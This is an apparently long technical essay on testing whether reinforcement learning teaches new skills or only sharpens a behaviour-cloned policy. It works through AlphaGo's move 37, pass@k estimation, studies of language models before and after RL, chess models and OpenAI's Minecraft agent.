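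The real delay may have been longer. AlphaGo's search used the clone at a temperature of 0.67, and Google did not say whether its figure for the move's probability came from before or after that temperature was applied. If it came from before, the search's prior for the move would have been a few in a million, and it would have taken a few hundred thousand simulations to visit the move for the first time. That may still have been feasible, since one processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second and the version that beat Fan Hui could run on 1,202 processors.

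The average result Q(a) combined the value network's prediction of the winner from a position with the result of playing the game out using the fast policy. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the value network must have supplied the high estimate, because the fast policy had learned from human games. This doesn't quite follow, because a playout's result depends on who wins from the position after the move, however unlikely a human was to reach that position. Playouts could therefore also have favoured the move.

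Bailey's stronger point is that nothing guaranteed the search would try the move. An untried move's bonus keeps growing with the total number of visits, so an endless search would eventually try every move with a prior above zero, but a search with a time limit might stop before trying this one.

The 1 in 10,000 is therefore the clone's probability for a move that the whole program found using its search, value network and playouts. It is not evidence that reinforcement learning had taught a policy network to play the move, which would require the RL policy's own probability for move 37. Google's post does not give that number. If it was also 1 in 10,000, the search and value estimates found the move, but if it was 30%, training had already taught the policy to consider it.

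Reinforcement learning did contribute through the value network. For the version that played Lee, the team trained this network on the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and repeated the procedure several times. But search can improve on a clone without reinforcement learning, as Jacob and colleagues showed with their clones of human chess and Go players. We therefore can't use a low prior for the program's final move to separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of search.

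### One rare move proves little

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If most of them each have a probability just below 1 in 10,000, their combined probability is at most 250 × 0.0001, or 2.5%. A player makes about 75 moves in a game of typical length, so at that upper limit, a clone that samples its moves would play at least one of these rare moves in 85% of its games. If their combined probability were only a tenth as large, 0.25%, the clone would still play one in 17% of its games.

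Clones leave a good deal of probability outside their most likely moves. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and when Miłosz and colleagues' clone sampled its own games, its five most likely moves held 81% of the probability on average, leaving 19% for the rest.

People play rare moves too. Google gave the same figure of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. Under the 0.25% assumption, five games of 150 moves each would contain about two moves this rare. Most moves this rare would be poor. Move 37 was both rare and good, which is much stronger evidence than rarity alone. But commentators picked it out afterwards from a whole match, which was likely to contain some striking move.

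Counting rare moves over positions chosen in advance avoids this problem. For each position, the tester adds up the clone's probabilities for all moves that fall below some threshold. The total over all positions is the number of rare moves the clone would be expected to play. Suppose that total is 5 over 1,000 positions, and the RL policy plays 60 such moves, most of which the judge prefers to the clone's choice. Chance is very unlikely to produce that excess. If the RL policy plays only 6, the difference is well within what chance would produce.

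### Whether a clone's tiny probabilities are accurate

All these calculations assume that the clone is calibrated, meaning that the recorded players choose moves as often as it predicts. For example, they should choose about one in every 10,000 of the moves it rates at 1 in 10,000. The results usually reported for such networks do not establish calibration. The 57.0% accuracy of AlphaGo's clone, and the 60.4% that a later network reached on the same human games, measure only how often the expert chose the network's top move. A network could match these scores and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare moves.

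Training does little to correct the clone's probabilities for rare moves, because errors in them barely raise the loss. If people play a move once in 10,000 times and the clone gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000, the error adds about 0.00014 nats to the expected loss in that position. Predicting 0.4 for a move that people play half the time adds about 0.02 nats, roughly 150 times as much, so training mostly corrects errors of that larger kind.

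The AlphaGo team could have checked the clone's low probabilities directly against the million positions it set aside for testing. If each position had just one move that the clone rated close to 1 in 10,000, players should have made about 100 of those moves. A count of 30 or 300 would mean that those probabilities were seriously wrong.

Even a clone that passed this test could be badly wrong about a single move. The moves it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 might include both senseless ones that nobody plays and subtle ones that a strong player finds once in a hundred games, and their average frequency could still match that probability. Such an average is a poor guide to a move like Move 37.

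The probability also depends on who the recorded players were. The KGS players whose games trained AlphaGo's published clone were ranked 6 to 9 dan, and more than a third of those games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A top professional in an even match might choose a given move much more or less often. So "a human" in Google's sentence means a player like those in the recordings.

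When the clone gave a move a tiny probability, the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude. Despite these doubts, a difference between 30% and 3% is usually reliable, but one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 may well not be.

### Which chess mistakes training corrected

There is much less of this uncertainty when the clone gave the move a higher probability, and in that range Miłosz and colleagues found a clear pattern. Their 100,000 puzzles contain 231,739 positions in which the solver has to move, and the greedy clone chose a wrong move in 6,840 of them. The team grouped these 6,840 positions by the probability the clone had given to the right move, then counted how many of the mistakes the two RL policies with KL penalties corrected in greedy play.

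| Clone's probability for the right move | Positions the clone got wrong | Share corrected after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.30 | 2,208 | About 41% |

The RL policies also corrected fewer of the mistakes where the clone had ranked the right move lower. The right move was the clone's second choice in 71% of the mistakes, and the policies corrected 29% of these. They corrected 11% of the mistakes where it ranked third and about 5% where it ranked fourth or fifth. Neither policy corrected any of the 186 mistakes where it ranked sixth or lower.

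Miłosz and colleagues call this near-miss promotion, meaning that training turned moves the clone had rated slightly less probable than its first choice into the most probable ones. Where the RL policies corrected a mistake, the clone had typically given the wrong move only 6.5 percentage points more probability than the right one, compared with 24 points where the mistake remained. The promoted moves ended up with large leads. The forward-KL policy raised the probability of the moves it recovered by an average of 36 points, and the reverse-KL policy by 42.

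This is sharpening by the definitions used here, because the clone already played nearly all the recovered moves at least once in twenty draws. The puzzles the policies newly solved were still fairly hard, with an average difficulty rating of about 2,020, compared with 1,429 for the puzzles the clone could already solve and 2,190 for those it failed.

Training favoured the right moves, though mainly where the choice between moves was already close. Any small change to a network's weights will flip some close decisions, so near misses would be the first mistakes to disappear even if training had taught the network nothing. But random changes should spoil at least as many correct close decisions as they repair, whereas the forward-KL policy gained 1,405 puzzles and lost 383, and the reverse-KL policy gained 1,378 and lost 398. The two policies also had 1,198 of their gained puzzles in common.

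Training left most of the mistakes in the top group uncorrected, so a high prior probability was not enough. The network's forecast of the result may be part of the reason, because the training algorithm rewarded a move only when that forecast improved. In five of the six recovered positions that the team examined closely, the clone's forecast was already better for the winning move than for the move it played, so trying the winning move once would have given training a useful signal. The team picked these six positions by hand, so they illustrate this explanation but do not establish it.

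### Why the cut-off at 0.05 is not a general limit

If the 390 positions are independent, finding no corrections among them puts the true rate below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence, so the result is solid for this training run. But a probability of 0.05 is not small, so the clone could easily have produced some of the moves that these runs failed to promote. The cut-off reflects how the team trained the policy as much as what the clone had learned.

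The length of training matters most. Take a position with only two moves, in which the better one starts with probability p. Under the policy gradient, the push on it is p(1 − p) times its advantage in win rate. The training it needs to draw level is then proportional to

1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p).

This comes to 3.6 for a move that starts at a probability of 0.30, 25 for one at 0.05 and about 10,000 for one at 0.0001. The second move needs seven times as much training as the first, and the third nearly 2,800 times as much. A real network shares its weights across positions, so practice in one can help or hurt in another, but the calculation shows why a run of 2,000 steps would first promote moves that started with higher probabilities. It also suggests that a longer run would promote some that started lower.

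The adaptive temperature probably slowed recovery further. Both policies in the recovery table trained with it, and it concentrated play on the likeliest moves whenever the forecast looked settled. At a temperature of 0.3, a move with one twelfth of the top move's probability is drawn about one four-thousandth as often as the top move. The algorithm corrected for drawing from a sharpened policy, but it capped the correction too low to make up for rare moves being drawn too seldom.

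The KL penalty seems less important than one might expect. Suppose a position has two moves, with prior probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and a win counts as 1. At the penalty's strength of 0.01, the best policy favors the first move once that move's expected score is about 0.03 higher under the reverse penalty, or 0.02 higher under the forward one. A winning tactic often gains more than that. The penalty may still have slowed progress, but the team measured recovery by prior probability only for policies trained with a penalty, so their data cannot separate its effect from that of the short training run.

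Training with search can go much further, because the search examines moves that the policy would rarely sample. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go this way from random weights, without human games. It chose each move by a search of 1,600 simulations and trained its network to match how often the search had visited each move. If the search often visited a move that the network had given a low probability, training raised that probability, and later searches could start from the higher value.

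The program also added random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. With 250 legal moves and the settings in the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, the noise raises a given move's prior above 2.5% in about one search in a hundred, however low the original prior was.

AlphaGo Zero also trained on far more data. In three days it played 4.9 million games and trained on about 1.4 billion positions (700,000 batches of 2,048), compared with two million in the chess study. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations nobody had known. Under random play, a particular ten-move sequence has a probability of around 1 in 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning reached such sequences through many intermediate policies, each of which made the next step more likely.

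AlphaGo Master started from a clone trained on human games, unlike its close relative AlphaGo Zero, which used the same learning algorithm and network design. Master won 60 games out of 60 against top professionals online and was rated 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Master also had a different network design and search from that version, so the difference in rating does not measure what reinforcement learning added to the clone. One would measure that by looking up the probabilities the clone gave to the moves that Master's network ranked first without search.

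## Giving the clone many attempts

When many different sequences of moves can win, or success takes thousands of small actions, the tester can let the clone try the task many times and count its successes instead of looking up its probabilities. The tester can use those counts to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and compare it with the RL policy's.

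### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each puzzle and note whether any of them succeeded, but the result is noisy. Yue and colleagues use a better estimator, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021). The tester makes n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c successes and calculates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Each choice is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for example, pass@10 comes to 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 19.1%. Putting the observed success rate of 2% into the formula 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ gives 18.3%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. The score for a whole test is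 the average over its puzzles.

The estimator helps little when k is close to n. At k = n it is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the last point on each curve depends only on whether each problem was solved at least once. If all n attempts at a puzzle fail, the upper 95% confidence limit for pass@n is still 95%. If the tester makes ten times as many attempts as k and all of them fail, the upper limit for pass@k drops to 26%.

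### What crossing curves mean

Suppose a clone solves each of ten puzzles 5% of the time, while the RL policy solves six of them 95% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per puzzle | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| RL policy | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The clone overtakes the RL policy at 18 attempts. Training made the agent reliable on six puzzles but unable to solve the other four, and a test with one attempt per puzzle would have shown only a large improvement. If training had instead raised the success rate from 5% to 50% on every puzzle, the two curves would have met near 100% without crossing. If the RL curve stays above the clone's at every number of attempts tested, training may have added a new skill, although the clone might still catch up with more attempts.

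The curves show how many puzzles each policy solves, but not which ones. An RL policy could learn to solve one puzzle that the clone never solves, stop solving four others, and so solve fewer puzzles overall than the clone. So the tester should also list the puzzles that only the RL policy solved and give the clone many more attempts at those.

Some puzzles will be solved only by the RL policy by chance. If the RL policy and the clone each solve a puzzle once in 64 attempts on average, each has a 37% chance of failing all 64 attempts. In a collection of such puzzles, about 23% would be solved only by the RL policy and another 23% only by the clone, even though the two are equally good. A new skill becomes plausible when the RL-only group is much larger than the clone-only group and the clone still fails the RL-only puzzles after extra attempts.

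### Running the test in a game

1. Choose the positions before seeing either policy's results. Each needs a solution that a program can check, such as a forced checkmate or an exit to reach.
2. Use the same opponent for both policies, with fixed replies where possible. Fix the game's own random events too, such as the cards or the layout of a maze, but give the policy a fresh random seed for each attempt.
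3. On a separate set of positions, find the best temperature for each policy at each k.
4. Make several times k attempts at every position, with the same limit on the number of moves.
5. Calculate pass@k for each position. Then redraw the set of positions at random many times, with replacement, to get a confidence interval for the difference between the policies.

The best temperature depends on k, the number of attempts. A greedy policy facing fixed replies repeats the same attempt, so its pass@1,000 is no better than its pass@1. A larger k favors more varied attempts, and so a higher temperature.

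Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for all models, with top-p, a common sampling setting, at 0.95. At this value, the model samples only from the most likely options whose probabilities add up to 95%. In the three-move example, moves A and B together have exactly 95%, so this setting would remove the winning move C, and the clone would fail however often it tried. A tester who wants to know what a clone can do in many attempts should turn top-p off.

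The number of positions limits the precision at large k. If a policy solves 60% of 30 positions, the 95% interval extends about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for 500 positions. Making more attempts at the same 30 positions doesn't narrow the interval much.

Whether a policy wins at least once in k whole games is a poor measure of its skill, because it also depends on the opponent's mistakes. If an opponent blunders so badly in 2% of its games that any competent player would win, a clone that wins only those games has an 87% chance of winning at least one game in 100. The RL policy benefits from the same blunders, so the two scores approach each other as k grows, even if RL taught new skills. Lucky cards have the same effect in poker. Starting each attempt from a position with a proven win, against a strong engine, removes most of this problem. In long tasks, the number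 of rounds of interaction in each attempt also matters, and a variant called pass@(k,T) accounts for it.

### How far a random player gets

When k is large, a clone can also solve a puzzle by luck. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves and the puzzle has one correct move at each step. A player who chooses moves uniformly at random finds a two-move solution once in 900 attempts on average, and has a 68% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

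| Exact moves needed | Random player, 64 attempts | Random player, 1,024 attempts | Largest k that keeps it below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | Almost 100% | None |
| 2 | 7% | 68% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4% | 271 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 8,140 |

The last column can be used as a limit on k for puzzles of each length. Real positions vary in their number of legal moves, and some have more than one winning move, so the safest control is a random player given the same number of attempts under the same rules. Only the clone's lead over this player counts as evidence of skill. Multiple-choice questions are especially easy to get right by guessing, since ten random guesses at a question with five options include the right answer 89% of the time.

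### Language models before and after RL

Yue and colleagues brought pass@k into a debate over language models. Developers train these models with RL on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding each answer that passes an automatic check. The base model, which is the model before RL, has learned mainly to predict text, so it corresponds to a clone of human writing. The team compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL versions on mathematics, programming and diagram-based geometry problems, using the same prompts for both.

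In the main comparisons, the RL versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model beat its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

To track the change during training, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

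| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. Over those steps the model became more reliable, with almost no drop in pass@256, the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. Later training improved pass@1 mainly on the problems the model was practising, and pass@256 on new problems fell by about 4 points.

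The loss also didn't appear in every comparison. When the team compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly above the base model. Differences this small could easily be noise.

The team also looked at individual problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the base model solved 23, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. That one may reflect a new skill, but a single problem could also be due to chance.

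A wrong argument can end in the right number, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL version for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions for 5 of 6 clear cases from the base model and 4 of 6 from the RL version. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although these checks cover few problems. The curves also crossed in programming, where a solution that passes all its tests is unlikely to be a guess.

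Another possible explanation is that RL made the model's answers too alike, so extra attempts added little. The team raised the RL version's temperature until its answers matched the base model's in entropy, a measure of variety. Its scores at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lack of variety accounts for only part of the gap.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some researchers object to the measure. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Wen and colleagues to count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. This would lower the score of a base model that reaches right answers through bad arguments. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites the work by Wen and colleagues and another study, ProRL, as evidence that RL can improve reasoning.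 ProRL reports that longer, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve.

Cai and colleagues accept much of the original finding and propose a cause. A common RL method called GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none scores above the average, so the reward provides no signal. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight. At that size, a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts has a success in only about 3% of groups, so the model usually learns nothing from it.

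Cai and colleagues tried to make these problems useful for training. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem, then chose ten it had solved only after many attempts and ten it had not solved at all. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to those twenty and continued with ordinary RL. They tested five models on 560 problems each.

Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved, and the versions trained with the new method left 350. The trained versions solved 226 of the 538 but failed on 38 that the base versions had solved. A second set of attempts by the base versions would also have solved some of the 538, but gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the gains.

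This result doesn't show that RL alone can produce a new skill, because the teacher's solutions came first. It is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's answers extends what a model can solve.

The scores for ordinary RL vary widely between models. Pass@256 rose on all three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, from 12.2% to 36.7% on one of them, but fell on all three for a Llama model, from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. These results don't fit a general rule that RL narrows what a model can do.

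But some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One model, from the DeepSeek-R1 family built for long reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7% in 256. If it often reached its output limit or put its answers in the wrong format, training could have raised pass@256 by making the answers shorter or better formatted. Tests of game agents have the same problem when a language model chooses a good move but writes it incorrectly.

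### Are game-playing agents different?

Yue and colleagues contrast their result with RL in games, where they say agents such as AlphaGo Zero and programs that learned Atari games often discover new strategies. They offer two explanations for the difference. First, a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, which makes random exploration nearly hopeless. Second, RL for language models starts from a trained model, which makes useful answers possible but also confines the search to answers like those the model already produces.

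The paper didn't measure pass@k for any game-playing agent, so its contrast between games and language models is an argument, not a test result. The starting points also differ. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, and it clearly acquired skills that random play lacks. Testing whether games are really different would require starting from a clone, as the language-model experiments in effect do.

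The chess results of Miłosz and colleagues, whose clone imitated a search program, allow a rough estimate of the effect of extra attempts. On the hard puzzles, the arithmetic mean of the solution probabilities, which is pass@1 against fixed replies, was 30.2% for the clone and 60.0% for the RL policy trained without an extra term. The RL policy's geometric mean was only 0.010. If it solves 60% of the puzzles almost every time, its probabilities for the other 40% must have a geometric mean of about one in 100,000. Even 1,024 attempts would then raise its 60% by less than a percentage point.

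The geometric mean of the clone's solution probabilities was 0.199, so at most 28% of the puzzles can have a solution probability below 0.003. The clone's pass@1,024 is therefore at least about 69%, and its curve probably crosses the RL policy's, as happened with the language models. This conclusion assumes that the RL policy's probabilities are nearly all very high or very low, which the reported averages suggest but don't prove.

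The chess policy trained with a forward KL penalty did better than the clone on both averages, so there is no sign that it lost puzzles overall. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they added a weak KL penalty to a language model's training. Pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 fell well below that of the version without the penalty. Such penalties evidently vary in how much of the original model's range they preserve.

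### Language models that play chess

Chess-playing language models fall between the two cases because they combine a game with a model trained mostly on text. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) made a clone by training a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 12,002 examples, each with a move chosen by Stockfish, a chess search program, and a written explanation. Kshirsagar then trained one version with RL while it still reasoned in words. For another, Kshirsagar first replaced part of the written reasoning with internal vectors that the model fed back to itself, and then applied RL.

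The reward was −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate. Other moves earned between 0 and 1, depending on how much worse they were than Stockfish's choice. The table gives results on 100 positions.

| Model | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, after RL | 52 | 10 | 0 |
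| Silent reasoning, before RL | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Silent reasoning, after RL | 61 | 9 | 0 |

The disappearance of the false claims is well established, since the final model made only 5 in a larger run of 1,000 positions. The rise in legal moves is less certain. In the silent version, the margin of error is about 14 points either way if the two sets of results are treated as independent, which is as large as the gain itself. The final model scored 56.7% in the larger run. A real improvement is still likely because legal moves rose by a similar amount in the other version.

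Agreement with Stockfish didn't improve. Kshirsagar considers 10% close to chance, because a typical test position offered about ten legal moves. That is low for chess, where about 35 is usual, and a random choice among 35 would match only about 3% of the time. In either case, RL produced more legal moves without producing more of the best ones. The reward may explain this, since a terrible legal move scores one point more than an illegal one, and the best move scores only one point more than a terrible one.

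Each model had only one greedy attempt per position, so the results don't show whether RL sharpened an existing skill or added a new one. A follow-up could sample the imitation-trained model perhaps 20 times in each position where its greedy answer was illegal or claimed a false checkmate. If some of the samples were legal in nearly all those positions, RL had mainly made the model more reliable at following rules it already followed some of the time.

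Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, had more success improving move quality. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chess data, much of it computed by engines, then applied RL on four tasks. After RL, the best model played the strongest moves more often and weak moves less often in 400 test positions. It also made fewer false statements about the board.

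Models tended to score higher after RL if they had previously scored higher, mentioned fewer illegal moves in their reasoning, and been rated better at reasoning by another language model. We would expect this if RL mostly strengthened existing abilities, but a better starting point would also make new ones easier to learn. A rise in average move quality is equally ambiguous unless we know how likely the model was to choose the better moves before RL.

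The study also found that models that had learned to immediately name the best move became strong after RL, but their written reasoning often had little to do with the move they chose. Models that had learned to predict whole lines of play reached similar strength with reasoning that matched their moves. A pass@k score that checked the reasoning would mark many of the first group's good moves as failures, although both groups played about equally well.

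Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to language models on chess puzzles and found that performance plateaued. Kshirsagar reports that the models' moves stayed well below expert level, and that Hwang and colleagues traced this to gaps in what the models understood about chess before RL. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that listing the legal moves in the prompt was important. Dionisopoulos and colleagues saw clearer gains, possibly because of their extra chess training before RL, but the studies differ in models, rewards and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

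Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to make RL less dependent on what the model already tends to play. Their method lists the allowed moves in the prompt and samples a group of answers. If the engine's preferred move isn't among them, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and samples again, until the preferred move appears or the budget runs out. This forces a model that keeps repeating one favourite move to try others. They report better results than with ordinary RL on both puzzles and full games. If a policy trained this way starts to play a move that the original model almost never chose, the reason may be that the program removed the model's usual moves from the list during training.

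### Moves the clone failed to copy

A clone can also lack moves that the recorded player did make. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, call the relevant property demonstrator action coverage, where the demonstrator is the recorded player. A clone has coverage γ if, in every position and for every move,

clone's probability ≥ γ × demonstrator's probability.

With γ = 0.1, the clone may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce one of the demonstrator's moves. If γ is zero, the clone never produces some of those moves.

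Suppose a position has 20 legal moves and the demonstrator plays one of them 2% of the time. If the recordings contain the position 50 times, there is a 36% chance that this move never appears, and a clone that copies the observed frequencies will then give it a probability of zero. Suppose also that the move wins 90% of the time and all others win 40%. The demonstrator wins 41% of its games from this position and the clone 40%, so the two look equal when scored on one attempt. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 38,000 games by each player. But RL that learns only from the clone's own play will never try the missing move, so it can't discover how often that move wins.

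Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can happen even though no other imitation method would do substantially better on a single attempt in the worst case. They construct two tasks that differ only in the effect of a rarely recorded action. With too few recordings, at least half the clones never take that action. No amount of practice with such a clone can reveal which task it faces.

One remedy is to make the clone play a random move now and then, but this also spoils its play in positions it has learned well. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness where the recordings are sparse. For a position that occurs in the data, they calculate

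(times the move was recorded + 1) / (times the position was recorded + number of legal moves),

and mix a small share of this with the ordinary clone. In the example, the missing move gets 1/70 from the formula. In a game of 40 decisions, their rule sets the share at 1/40, so the final probability is about 1 in 2,800. Uniform random moves would have to make up 0.7% of play in every position to give the same result, and about a quarter of all games would then contain at least one. With the formula, a position recorded 10,000 times gets a random move only about once in 20,000 visits.

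They prove that this method preserves the clone's performance guarantee for a single attempt, up to a constant factor, and that its coverage is close to the best possible under that condition. A probability of 1 in 2,800 is still low, so RL would need many practice attempts to benefit from it.

Their experiments used robots, not games. In a simulated lifting task, they collected 1,000 attempts from each clone, trained a value estimate on them, and used it to choose among several actions the clone proposed. The standard clone then succeeded 59.4% of the time and the modified one 74.2%. In a task of moving a can, a simpler method of adding noise did slightly better than theirs after 1,000 attempts, at 77.9% against 75.0%, and slightly worse after 2,000.

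Neural networks for board games rarely give a legal move a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in ten million has nearly the same effect on training as zero. When the demonstrator is a search program, a tester can measure coverage directly by running the search on new positions and dividing the clone's probability for each move by the search's probability. This is harder with human recordings because few positions recur often enough to show how frequently people choose a rare move.

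## Long games: testing the parts and the whole

As in the earlier twenty-step example, a clone may be able to do every part of a long game and still almost never finish. Suppose a game has ten stages and the clone gets through each one 30% of the time. It finishes about once in 170,000 games. If RL raises the success rate at every stage to 90%, the agent finishes 35% of its games. Counting finished games would suggest that RL taught a new skill, although the clone could already do each stage some of the time.

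A clone that reliably passed nine stages but could never pass the tenth would also finish no games before RL and many afterwards. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to start the clone partway through the task.

### Starting from saved states

1. Divide the task into stages whose end a program can detect, such as a new item in the inventory.
2. Save the game at the start of each stage, with the necessary items already in hand. Save many such states from different games.
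3. Start the clone many times from each state, with a fixed time limit, and record how often it finishes the stage. Do the same with the RL policy.
4. Multiply the clone's success rates for all the stages.
5. Let the clone play the whole task from the beginning, and compare its success rate with the product.

Testing by stages takes far less play than testing whole games. With 200 attempts at each of the ten stages in the example, the product of the stage success rates is accurate to within a factor of about two. Measuring the clone's success rate that accurately from whole games would take about 1.5 million games.

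The product of the clone's stage success rates equals its whole-game rate only if each stage starts from states the clone reaches by itself, with the time it would have left. Starting from states saved from expert games usually inflates the clone's success rates, because experts reach each stage with spare materials and plenty of time. The tester can collect the clone's own starting states even if the clone never finishes a game. The clone attempts the first stage until it has, say, 100 successes, then starts the second stage from the states where those attempts ended, and so on.

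In this chain, the clone passes each stage 30% of the time. If it can return to its last saved state after each failure, it needs about 33 stage attempts to finish the task, compared with about 170,000 whole games without saving.

Starting the clone from an expert's states is still useful for comparison. If it finishes a stage 60% of the time from those states but only 5% from states it reached itself, it can do the stage but arrives badly prepared.

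### OpenAI's Minecraft agent

In the video game Minecraft, players gather raw materials and make tools that let them gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a clone on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the team trained another network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, using 1,962 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. This network got 90.6% of keypresses right on contractor play it had not trained on. The clone learned to imitate the actions that this network inferred from the online videos.

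The clone acts 20 times a second through a mouse and keyboard, so an hour of play contains 72,000 actions. Most later tools require a workbench called a crafting table. The contractors made an average of 5.44 crafting tables an hour and the clone made 0.19, so at most 19% of the clone's hour-long games contained one.

The clone also never completed the full sequence needed to smelt iron. If that was true in all 2,500 games in which the team counted items, we can be 95% confident that the clone completes the sequence in fewer than about one in 830 games.

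These low rates may understate the clone's skill. The players in the videos had many different aims, and Baker and colleagues note that they could not ask the clone to perform a particular task. The clone may have been able to make a crafting table in many games where it did something else instead.

The team then used RL to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20. The agents earned a reward for each item along the way, so they could learn one stage at a time without ever completing the sequence. Training lasted about 1.3 million games and used a clone with 248 million parameters, about half the size of the clone whose crafting tables the team had counted.

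| Starting point for RL | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | Almost no reward; logs never collected reliably |
| General clone | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game clone | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game clone | No | Nothing beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Training from random weights failed because the agent was very unlikely to chop even one log by chance. Chopping a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and Baker and colleagues estimate a random player's chance of producing them at one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

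The team made the early-game clone by training the general clone further to imitate videos whose descriptions suggested that the player was starting a new world. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the general clone, but the team saw no new behaviour. The general clone had already trained on all these videos, and the extra imitation mostly made it do useful early things more often. RL starting from the early-game clone got past iron smelting, but RL starting from the general clone did not. This supports the view that the clone's initial success rates can determine how far RL gets, although the extra training may also have improved skills that the team did not count.

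The success rates for successive items show where the final agent was strong. Players need an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, for example, so dividing each item's rate by the previous item's rate gives a rough success rate for the step between them.

| Stage | RL agent | Human players with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe, from the start | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds, after an iron pickaxe | About 25% | About 26% |
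| Diamond pickaxe, after diamonds | About 13% | About 80% |

The agent made iron pickaxes more often than people did and, once it had one, was about as good at finding diamonds. It fell far behind people at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe. It may often have run out of time or found fewer than the three diamonds needed. Starting games with three diamonds and the other materials in hand would show whether it could make the pickaxe reliably.

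### What the Minecraft team measured and what it inferred

Baker and colleagues attribute two of these failures to skills that the clone had or lost, but in the main text they infer those skills from whole games. Tests that start from saved game states could check both explanations.

| Result | Explanation offered | Test |
|---|---|---|
| RL from the general clone never produced iron ingots | The clone smelts too rarely, even with the materials in hand | Give the clone ore, fuel and a furnace, and count the ingots |
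| Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games | RL erased later skills while the agent practised earlier ones | Save the policy at intervals during training, and give each copy the materials for a wooden pickaxe |

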